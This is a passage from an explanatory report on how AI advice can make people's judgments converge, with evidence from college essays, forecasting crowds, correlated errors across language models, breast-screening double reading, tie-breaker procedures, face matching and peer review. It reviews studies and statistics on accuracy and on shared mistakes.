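A change over time can also have causes other than AI. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of Moon and colleagues' research, reports checks that ruled out trends from before ChatGPT and effects of the pandemic. But the mix of applicants or the questions universities asked may have changed. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions, while still allowing applicants to write about how race had affected their lives. Most applicants in the 2022–23 round had little time to use ChatGPT before their deadlines,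 so the first full round with ChatGPT was also the first after the ruling. Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among applicants from minority groups, who had the most reason to write differently because of the ruling.

In three controlled experiments, AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and more similar ideas, including among applicants from the larger study. This strengthens the case that AI contributed to the national change by showing that it can cause the pattern, but the experiments don't measure how much of the change it caused. That depends on how many applicants used AI and how they used it. Asking a model to correct a finished essay probably reduces variety less than asking it for a first draft.

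Similar doubts apply to science. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers who used AI published more and received more citations, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank. AI may have drawn those researchers towards the same topics, or may have been most useful to those already working on popular topics with plenty of data.

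## Do groups that consult AI lose accuracy, and would different AI systems help?

Forecasts, unlike essays, can be checked against what happened, so they can show whether convergence makes a group less accurate. The few direct tests have found no consistent loss of accuracy, but they are too small to rule one out. Consulting systems from different companies probably restores only part of the lost variety in judgments, because these systems make many of the same mistakes.

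### An experiment with 991 forecasters

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Participants could chat with an AI assistant throughout.

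One group had GPT-4-Turbo as an assistant, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

The researchers measured each error as the distance between the forecast and the true value, divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors to make the questions comparable. They expected the assistants to make the crowd less accurate by anchoring people on similar numbers. To test this, they calculated a median for each group on each question, then averaged the medians across questions.

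| Error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All six questions** | | | |
| Average participant | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| **Without the Bitcoin question** | | | |
| Average participant | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Over all six questions, the assistants reduced individual errors by 24% and 28%, and neither reduced the crowd's accuracy. But the Bitcoin question strongly influenced this result. Many participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and their forecasts were far too low. The biased assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 471% on the one about migrants, so it happened to help on the Bitcoin question by pushing people upwards.

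Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant still made individuals about 29% more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error, as people who worry about uniform advice would predict. The superforecasting assistant, however, made both individuals and the crowd more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the results, so they treat this analysis as exploratory. They conclude that their data do not consistently show a loss of crowd accuracy.

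Six questions are too few to settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasting group's crowd error was only 0.51 to 0.53, yet removing one question changed the estimate to 0.11. The interval therefore can't reflect how much the result depends on the choice of questions. Even if an assistant improved the crowd's forecast on five of the six questions, a simple sign test would not distinguish this from luck (p = 0.22).

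The experiment also tested convergence only indirectly, by comparing the crowds' accuracy rather than the diversity of their forecasts. Better individual forecasts could therefore have hidden a loss of diversity. The description of the crowd measure is ambiguous, because it refers both to median forecasts and to medians of the error scores. Only the error of the median forecast shows whether individual mistakes cancelled out. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the true value is 100, their median forecast has an error of 0, but their median error is 10.

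*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that it is also unclear why the assistants helped individuals. The biased assistant gave much worse forecasts than the other one but still made people more accurate. Discussing the question in numerical terms may have helped them regardless of the numbers they received. If so, people could get part of the benefit without their forecasts becoming more alike.

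### An expert crowd before and after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for the influence of language models in a real crowd, the people who forecast events on the website Metaculus. The site combines their forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the last crowd forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. He also asked three later models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for their probabilities.

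The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). This does not show that anyone copied a model, because new information could have moved the crowd towards the truth, and the models' answers also tended towards the truth. Spiro therefore used a regression to separate the two influences:

shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' answer − earlier forecast)

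Suppose the crowd had said 40% and the models said 80%. The last term then puts the models' influence at 0.9 percentage points, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so in this example the models' influence could range from a 1-point shift away from their answer to a 3-point shift towards it. Spiro calculates that if the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Reliable detection would take about 500 questions.

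Spiro also found no reduction in the variance of the crowd's forecasts (p = 0.94), but this test compared the crowd's forecasts for different questions. Individual forecasters could have come to agree much more closely on each question without changing the crowd's median, so the test provides little evidence about convergence.

The crowd's forecasts were also unlikely to show much influence from AI. ChatGPT had been available for only two months by 1 February, and it may have given different answers from the models that Spiro questioned later. A median also barely moves when only a few people copy a model. And Metaculus forecasters had good reason to ignore these models, because the crowd was more accurate. On the 568 questions in Spiro's full dataset, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 and the best model 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and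 the outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The gap has since narrowed. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues report in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that the best AI forecasting systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. Forecasters now have more reason to follow AI advice, so Spiro's result is weak evidence about what they do today.

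Spiro also compared the models' average errors on five topics with the crowd's. Before ChatGPT, both overestimated the probability of technology events by 25 percentage points, and their patterns of error across the topics correlated at 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. This change could easily be due to chance, because only 60 of the questions came from the later period.

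Spiro infers from the resemblance described earlier that the models learned people's biases from their training text. If so, a forecaster who consults a model may see her own mistake repeated and take it as confirmation. But some of the resemblance must arise because people's and models' forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. For example, if fewer technology projects succeeded than anyone could have foreseen, both people and models would look too optimistic about technology.

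### Correcting the average

A group's average can give a shared adviser too much weight even if every member uses the advice sensibly. Suppose a very large group of forecasters gives an average estimate of 40, and an AI that is as accurate as each of them estimates 60. Each person may be right to move halfway towards the AI's estimate, but if everyone does, the average becomes 50, which gives the AI half the weight. That is too much, because the original average combined the knowledge of many people and so was much more accurate than any one person's estimate or the AI's.

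*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, offers a correction called pivoting. It moves the average of the AI-assisted forecasts towards the average of people's initial forecasts to reduce the AI's influence, or away from it to increase that influence.

The worked model of a shared adviser shows how this can help. In that model, members of a very large group each give the AI a weight of one half, when the group should give it one sixth. Correcting this moves the group's average two-thirds of the way back to the initial average, from 50 to 43.3. The error variance then falls from 0.30 to 0.17, below the 0.20 of a group without AI. If the AI were much more accurate, with an error variance of 0.1, its weight should be two-thirds, and the average should move the other way, from 50 to 53.3.

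In three laboratory experiments, the INSEAD researchers found that pivoting was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the crowd without AI, and the simple average of AI-assisted forecasts. In many cases it was more accurate.

Pivoting requires people to record a forecast before they see the AI's. An organization that displays the AI output as soon as someone opens a file has no initial forecasts to use. In the worked model, the organization would also need to know how accurate the AI is and how strongly people's errors correlate, and it could estimate these only from past cases.

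*Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* describes another use for initial forecasts. The method sorts people into clusters with similar estimates, shows them advice, and identifies the better-informed cluster by how far people then change their estimates. This fits Yaniv's finding that people who know more give advice less weight.

### Wrong advice does more harm in a large crowd

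Averages are less useful when people vote on categories. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) uses a theoretical model and simulations to show that as a crowd grows, wrong advice does more harm relative to the benefit of right advice.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time without advice, 85% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. They decide by majority vote, and their answers are independent apart from the shared advice. The last column shows how often the AI has to be right for its advice to help overall.

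| Accuracy of the vote | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Accuracy the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 70% | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 people | 78% | 94% | 35% | 74% |
| 11 people | 92% | 99.7% | 25% | 90% |

When eleven people vote, the majority is usually right already, so correct advice helps little. But wrong advice pushes most of them towards the same mistake, and adding more voters then makes that mistake more likely to win. An AI that is right 80% of the time would therefore make each of these people more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. The 2021 simulated crowds of people classifying images showed a similar effect.

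Walzner and colleagues propose withholding more advice as the crowd gets larger. When they tried this in an image classification experiment, wrong advice did less harm and the crowd became more accurate. The drawback is that a member of a large crowd may have to work without advice that would have improved her own answer.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Spiro's results seem to rule out another possible remedy, which is for people to consult different systems. On the 568 questions, the correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average was 0.77, and it hardly changed when he excluded 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. By the usual formula, averaging three models with errors this similar reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

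But the figure of 0.77 exaggerates how much the models have in common, because the same outcome enters into every model's error. Suppose that two programs ignore the question and independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1 as their probabilities. If half of the events happen, the programs' errors will correlate at 0.75, only because both are measured against the same unpredictable events.

A fair comparison would need pairs of human forecasters answering the same questions. Spiro instead compares his figure with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites for people, so the gap between models and people could be much smaller than it looks.

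Other measures avoid this problem and still show that models are alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

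In the set of 71 models, having the same developer raised the rate of shared errors by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five points. More accurate models from competing companies may therefore offer less variety than less accurate ones.

Part of this agreement may not come from flaws the models share. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two independent test-takers who both answered wrongly would choose the same option more than a third of the time. The questions that the best models get wrong may also include many with misleading wording or a mistake in the answer key.

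*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for a model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. In an exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models still appeared to share some of their confident mistakes, and all four models tested got the same six questions wrong. The sample was small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compares language models with people using the Q-statistic, which is 0 if two judges' successes are independent and close to 1 if they tend to get the same cases right. The average was 0.86 for pairs of models and 0.39 for pairs of people. People therefore gained more from combining their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 61%, while the models' rose from 61% to 65%, so the group of models was still more accurate.

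Shared errors can matter even if every organization chooses its system independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 20 language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The study then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those excluded were probably poor matches whom any competent recruiter would reject, so the 20% is not all due to shared mistakes.

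### Dividing a crowd among several systems

Suppose the very large group in the worked model still gives AI advice half the weight, but each member consults one of three equally accurate systems, with a third of the group using each. The variance falls from 0.30 to 0.13 if the systems' errors are independent, but only to 0.27 if they correlate at 0.8. The group does better than it would without AI only if the correlation is below 0.4.

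The choice of systems therefore matters more than their number. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They then tested every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

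Aitchison and colleagues scored each combination on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. The best available combination scored 1.7 points lower when Grok 4 was removed, but less than 0.1 points lower when either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro was removed, so these two were almost interchangeable. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but it contributed most because its forecasts differed from the others'. The researchers give no confidence intervals and consider the order of the models more reliable than the exact differences.

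A person who switches from GPT-5 to Gemini for a second opinion may therefore gain very little. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about brand names and proposes choosing models by measured differences in how they reason. Discussion between models also seems to help only when the models differ. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model.

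*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested a larger group of 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access. On 94 questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training, the plain average of their answers had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. Weighting the models with a regression fitted to earlier questions reduced this to 0.241. The models with the largest weights tended to be those whose errors differed most from the others', and accuracy hardly affected the weights.

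Douven concludes that the improvement comes from combining different patterns of error. But a score of 0.241 is only slightly better than 0.25, so much of the improvement could come from making the forecasts less extreme. A simple formula that used only two of the models scored almost as well, at 0.243, and it can never produce a probability below 27% or above 73%.

These experiments combine models without any people. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* reports two experiments, with 947 and 1,198 participants, in which crowds whose members chose among several decision aids were more accurate than crowds whose members received the same aids at random. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to more diverse errors. Letting people choose their own AI system could have the same effect, but not if almost everyone chooses the same one.

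An organization could also deliberately create variety. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes anchoring different parts of a crowd on different wrong values, so that their errors partly cancel. By contrast, Schoenegger's biased assistant pushed everyone in the same direction. But few people would knowingly accept advice designed to mislead them, even if it made the group's average more accurate.

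### Consulting several systems at once

People can also each consult several systems instead of dividing the systems among themselves. They then have to decide what it means when the systems agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people in an online experiment to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases, first without help and then after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs.

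Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks, rising from about 71% to 74% on income and from about 64% to 68% on dating. The difference on reoffending was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

People responded strongly to unanimity. The table shows what participants with three AIs did when the majority of the AIs contradicted their first answer.

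| | AIs unanimous | AIs split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted the majority's answer when it was right** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |
| **Kept their own answer when it was right** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A dissenting AI made people more likely to keep a correct answer, but also more likely to reject good advice. When one of five AIs disagreed with the rest, people switched to the majority's answer less often on the reoffending task (down from 67% to 38%) and the dating task (down from 65% to 42%). When the five split three to two, participants became less confident on two of the three tasks, and their accuracy did not improve on any.

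The effect of dissent is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers did not assign it at random. AIs tend to agree on easy cases, where people may have other reasons to change their minds. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found evidence of a similar trade-off in a randomized experiment. When people always saw a second opinion beside an AI recommendation, they relied less on wrong recommendations but also less on right ones.

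Tsuchiya and Baba measured individual accuracy rather than agreement between participants, but their results suggest how a panel of AIs could spread a mistake. Suppose two people are both right about someone's income and a unanimous panel tells them they are wrong. If each has a 79% chance of giving in, as in the experiment, and they decide independently, both will adopt the mistake 62% of the time. With one dissenter on the panel, both will adopt it 16% of the time.

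Each AI in the experiment was a decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules, rather than a commercial language model, though GPT-4o wrote the explanations. All the trees for a task were trained on the same 500 cases, and the researchers selected trees that were right in exactly 70% of the test cases. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when AIs agree or disagree, but not how often systems from different companies disagree.

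The more independent a panel's members are, the more people should trust its unanimous answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that users see the same unanimous agreement whether all the advisers are right or all are wrong. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree in 37% of cases, and their unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they instead all repeat a single judgment in half of the cases, perhaps because they learned it from the same text, they agree in more than two-thirds of cases, but their unanimous answer is right only 76% of the time.

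People may also give too much weight to disagreement among advisers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in 61% of cases. A close vote does justify some doubt. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

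They also suggest comparing a panel's rate of disagreement with the rate expected from independent advisers of the same accuracy. In the example with three advisers, the expected rate is 63% of cases. If the advisers disagree in less than a third of cases, they may be sharing errors, although the cases may also just be easy. An organization could make this comparison before it knows the right answers if it has a reasonable estimate of each adviser's accuracy.

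## Does a second person still check the first when both have seen the same advice?

Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers independently, so both miss the same cancer only 4% of the time. Their hospital buys a program that misses 10%, and both radiologists follow it completely. Each now misses half as many cancers, but the pair misses 10% instead of 4%, because the second reader no longer catches anything the first missed.

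The pair does better if only one of them follows the program. If the other works without it and finds 80% of the cancers that the program misses, the pair misses 2% of all cancers. But a tumour that is too faint for the program is probably also hard for a person to see. If the unaided radiologist finds only 60% of the cancers that the program misses, the pair misses 4%, the same as two unaided radiologists. Below 60%, two unaided radiologists would miss fewer cancers.

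Real readers don't follow AI advice this closely, so its effect on a second check depends on how often the second reader still catches the first one's mistakes. Most research can't show how often that happens. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review by Zhao, Packer and colleagues of 34 experiments with X-rays, CT and MRI, found that AI raised clinicians' average sensitivity from 67% to 79%, but these figures describe readers individually. The best evidence on pairs comes from breast screening, because European programmes normally have two people read each mammogram.

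### Pairs of readers in an experiment

Brancato, Magni and colleagues, in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, asked 26 Italian radiologists to read 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The radiologists first read them unaided, then read them again at least 15 days later with an AI program's marks and probabilities on the screen. The researchers then simulated double reading in two ways, by combining the unaided readings of every possible pair of radiologists and by combining each radiologist's unaided reading with the program's own verdict. A pair flagged a case if either member did.

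| | Cancers missed | Healthy breasts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided radiologist | 30.8% | 9.2% |
| One radiologist who sees the AI output | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| The AI alone | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Two unaided radiologists | 12.6% | 16.0% |
| One unaided radiologist and the AI | 8.2% | 17.0% |

Pairs of unaided radiologists both missed the same cancer more often than the 9.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Radiologists also tended to miss the same cancers as the program. The program missed five of the 30 cancers, and the average radiologist missed about half of those five, compared with 27% of the other 25. The program was still a better second reader than another radiologist, because it missed far fewer cancers than the average radiologist.

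The simulation leaves out the arrangement that matters most here, in which both radiologists have seen the AI output. Its result depends on their error correlation, r. If each misses a share m of cancers, then

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If m is 15.5%, the pair misses 2.4% when the radiologists' errors are independent and 15.5% when they are identical. The pair does worse than two unaided radiologists only if r is above about 0.78. It does better than one unaided radiologist combined with the AI only if r is below about 0.44.

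The lung pathologists discussed earlier had an estimated error correlation of 0.63 after seeing AI advice. If the same correlation held here, two advised radiologists would both miss 10.7% of cancers. That is better than two unaided radiologists, but worse than an AI and a radiologist working separately. An advised second radiologist would catch 31% of the cancers that the first missed, compared with 59% when both are unaided.

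The key number in this estimate comes from four pathologists doing a different task. The experiment was also limited because the AI session always came second, the radiologists could not see a woman's earlier mammograms, and a fifth of the cases showed cancer, far more than in real screening.

### Counting shared misses in real screening

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers that radiologists and an AI program missed at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 women's mammograms without seeing the program's output, and the program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. If either radiologist was suspicious or the score was 10, the case went to a meeting of three doctors, who could see what the program had marked. The unit found 115 cancers.

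| | Cancers missed | Cases sent to the meeting | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 27 | 887 | 494 |
| The AI | 13 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 10 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4 or 5 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | – | 2,264 | 838 |

The first radiologist missed 27 cancers, and the second caught 17 of them. Both missed the other ten, compared with about six if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.18, although neither had seen any advice. The program would have caught 22 or 23 of the 27.

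The last row has no figure for misses because the study could count only cancers that a radiologist or the program had flagged. A cancer that all three missed would be found later, if at all. The true overlap is therefore larger than these figures, both between the two radiologists and between the radiologists and the program.

Radiologists and the program also tended to miss different kinds of cancer. Nine of the ten cancers that only the program found were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing type. The program found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, which often show up only as a subtle distortion of the tissue, while the average radiologist found seven. But four of the 13 cancers that the program missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Two radiologists who both relied on the program would each have been more likely to miss those four.

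Variety among the readers came with more recalls. Two radiologists and the program together found ten more cancers than two radiologists alone, but with 149 more recalls. One radiologist and the program found five or six more cancers than two radiologists, with only 15 more recalls, though the difference in cancers found could be due to chance.

### When people overrule the AI reader

A second reader's disagreement is useful only if somebody acts on it. In British screening, a further stage called arbitration settles disagreements between readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens at arbitration when an AI from Google replaces the second reader. The researchers used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and knew which women had later developed cancer. Twenty-two clinicians,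 working in pairs, arbitrated the cases again.

One of the centres sends a case to arbitration only when the two readers disagree, so its figures show how often that happens. Two people disagreed on 3.9% of women, while a person and the AI disagreed on 9.4%. Some of the extra disagreements were useful, because the AI flagged many cancers that neither human reader had noticed and that doctors diagnosed only months or years later. However, arbitrators rejected most of these flags.

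| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 100% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Found between screenings | 15% | 6% | 32% | 9% |
| Found at the next screening | 13% | 6% | 34% | 8% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had rightly recalled a woman with cancer. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked only the correct place in 24 of them and entirely the wrong place in 36. In most of the rest, it had marked the cancer along with other, harmless areas. An arbitrator who sees nothing wrong at a marked spot has good grounds for rejecting the recommendation, even if there is cancer elsewhere.

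The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, so about 96% of these reversals were right. They could often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not have. This comparison may have misled them in some of the 93 cases, if a cancer had hardly changed since the last screening.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. One person and the AI detected about as many cancers as two people did.

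### Cancers that appear after a normal result

The most direct sign that a check has failed is an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. Every reader who looked at the mammogram either missed the cancer or failed to persuade the others. Some of these cancers were undetectable at the time. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviews 46 interval cancers. Radiologists who looked back at the original images saw no sign of cancer in 19. An AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and a wrong place in 11.

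The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. When two radiologists in the AI group read the same mammogram, both therefore had guidance from the same program.

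This did not lead to more interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these results make a large increase in shared misses unlikely.

The result is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but not about the second reader. About 90% of the women in the AI group had only one human reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so for most of them a program replaced the second person. The trial therefore can't show whether two radiologists who see the same marks still catch each other's mistakes. Comparing pairs who both see the marks with pairs in which only one does would answer that.

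The number of cancers found at screening is weaker evidence, because some may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women described in the same review, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. This increase does not measure how many cancers both readers missed.

England has started a much larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). With that many women, researchers could measure even modest differences in interval cancers if they follow the women for long enough.

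### Separate judgments and a tie-breaker

An organization can also hide the AI output from everyone who judges the case. Berger and colleagues simulated one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which an unaided second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree.

The gain over AI advice averages 4.45 percentage points but ranges from 0.2 points in one dataset to 6.6 in another. The two procedures differ only in how they resolve disagreements between the first person and the AI.

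| Disagreements that end with the right answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| An unaided second person decides | 71% | 47% |

Across the datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. Advised people adopted right advice a third of the time and rejected 80% of wrong advice, so they would settle 17.5 of these 34 disagreements correctly, while tie-breakers would settle 21. This gain of 3.5 points is slightly smaller than the measured one because the calculation uses averages from very different datasets. If advised people had adopted right advice half of the time and rejected wrong advice as often as before, they would have done as well as the tie-breakers.

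Tie-breakers, whom the AI could not have influenced, rejected its mistakes much less often than people who had seen its advice. This can happen because the procedure hides the AI's output from people but still gives them the same evidence. Suppose a cancerous mole looks harmless in a photograph, both to a classifier and to most dermatologists. One dermatologist notices something odd and calls it malignant. The procedure then hands the decision to a second dermatologist, who sees the same misleading photograph and will probably call the mole harmless, as the classifier did. Under AI advice, the first dermatologist would have kept the decision, and people who start with the right answer usually stick to it.

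The rare person who is right when the AI is wrong can therefore preserve the correct answer by refusing to change it, but may be outvoted when a tie-breaker is brought in. Tie-breaking still works overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An organization most worried about mistakes that the AI and most people share would gain little from it, and might do better with a tie-breaker who has other evidence, such as a physical examination or a biopsy.

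The procedure also depends on the tie-breaker's skill. People who did badly without help were 17 points more accurate with a highly skilled tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about a point less accurate with a weak one. Tie-breaking was less accurate than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time, so tie-breakers were too close to chance to improve on the AI.

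Tie-breaking needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases would take between 122 and 149 human judgments, compared with 100 for advice and 200 for full double reading. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for the disputed cases.

The results come from recombining judgments that people made in earlier experiments. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might look harder or guess what the AI had said. The procedure also misses cases where the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody looks again when they agree.

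### Advice before or after a first judgment

An easier way to preserve some independence is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using a task resembling a passport check, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

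In the most relevant experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with no advice and some with the AI's answer shown from the start. For the remaining pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their answer. The percentages below are derived from the published breakdown of their decisions.

| Participants' accuracy | First answer, before advice | Advice only after a contradiction | Advice from the start |
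|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| All pairs | 88% | 93% | 92% |

The timing of the advice made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it changed which mistakes people made. Kokje and colleagues report that people accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when they saw it from the start and in 0.9% when they saw it after giving a first answer. In another 1.92% of decisions with late advice, people's first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, so the advice gave them no reason to reconsider. In total, they shared the AI's mistake more often with late advice (2.82%) than with early advice (2.12%).

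The first column also suggests that early advice did less harm than it seems to. Before seeing any advice, people misjudged 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. When they saw the AI's wrong answer from the start, they misjudged 28%. Most of what looks like automation bias here may therefore be due to pairs that were hard for both people and the AI. But this comparison rests on only nine pairs of faces, since the AI was right about the other 111.

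People who had already committed to an answer were also reluctant to accept good advice. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time, consistent with earlier research on how people discount advice. Those who switched to the right answer were no more confident than people who answered wrongly.

Letting people decide whether to see the advice did not help either. In another experiment, 80 participants asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible.

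None of these people worked with a partner. In a related set of experiments, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI advice were no more accurate as a group than the AI alone, although some individuals were. For an organization that uses two checkers, the main advantage of recording each checker's answer before showing the AI's advice may be that these first answers show whether the checkers agreed before the AI could influence them, which their final answers cannot show.

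### Peer review

Journals and scientific conferences send each paper to several reviewers, partly so that one can catch a flaw the others miss. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a flaw and work independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they instead all rely on the same language model, which spots 60% of such flaws, each reviewer does better, but the chance that all three miss the flaw rises to 40%.

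Many peer reviewers use language models. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences after the release of ChatGPT. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in reviews that closely resembled others of the same paper. We would expect the link with similarity if models make reviews more alike, but it is only a correlation, and hurried reviewers might write generic, similar reviews without a model.

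In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues used a detection program to estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and another review of the same paper had different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if AI made no difference. Among papers close to the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

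A small shift towards leniency does not show that reviewers agree more, and the reviewers who chose to use AI may have been more lenient to begin with. Neither study measured whether AI-assisted reviewers overlook the same flaws, which is what matters most when one reviewer checks another.

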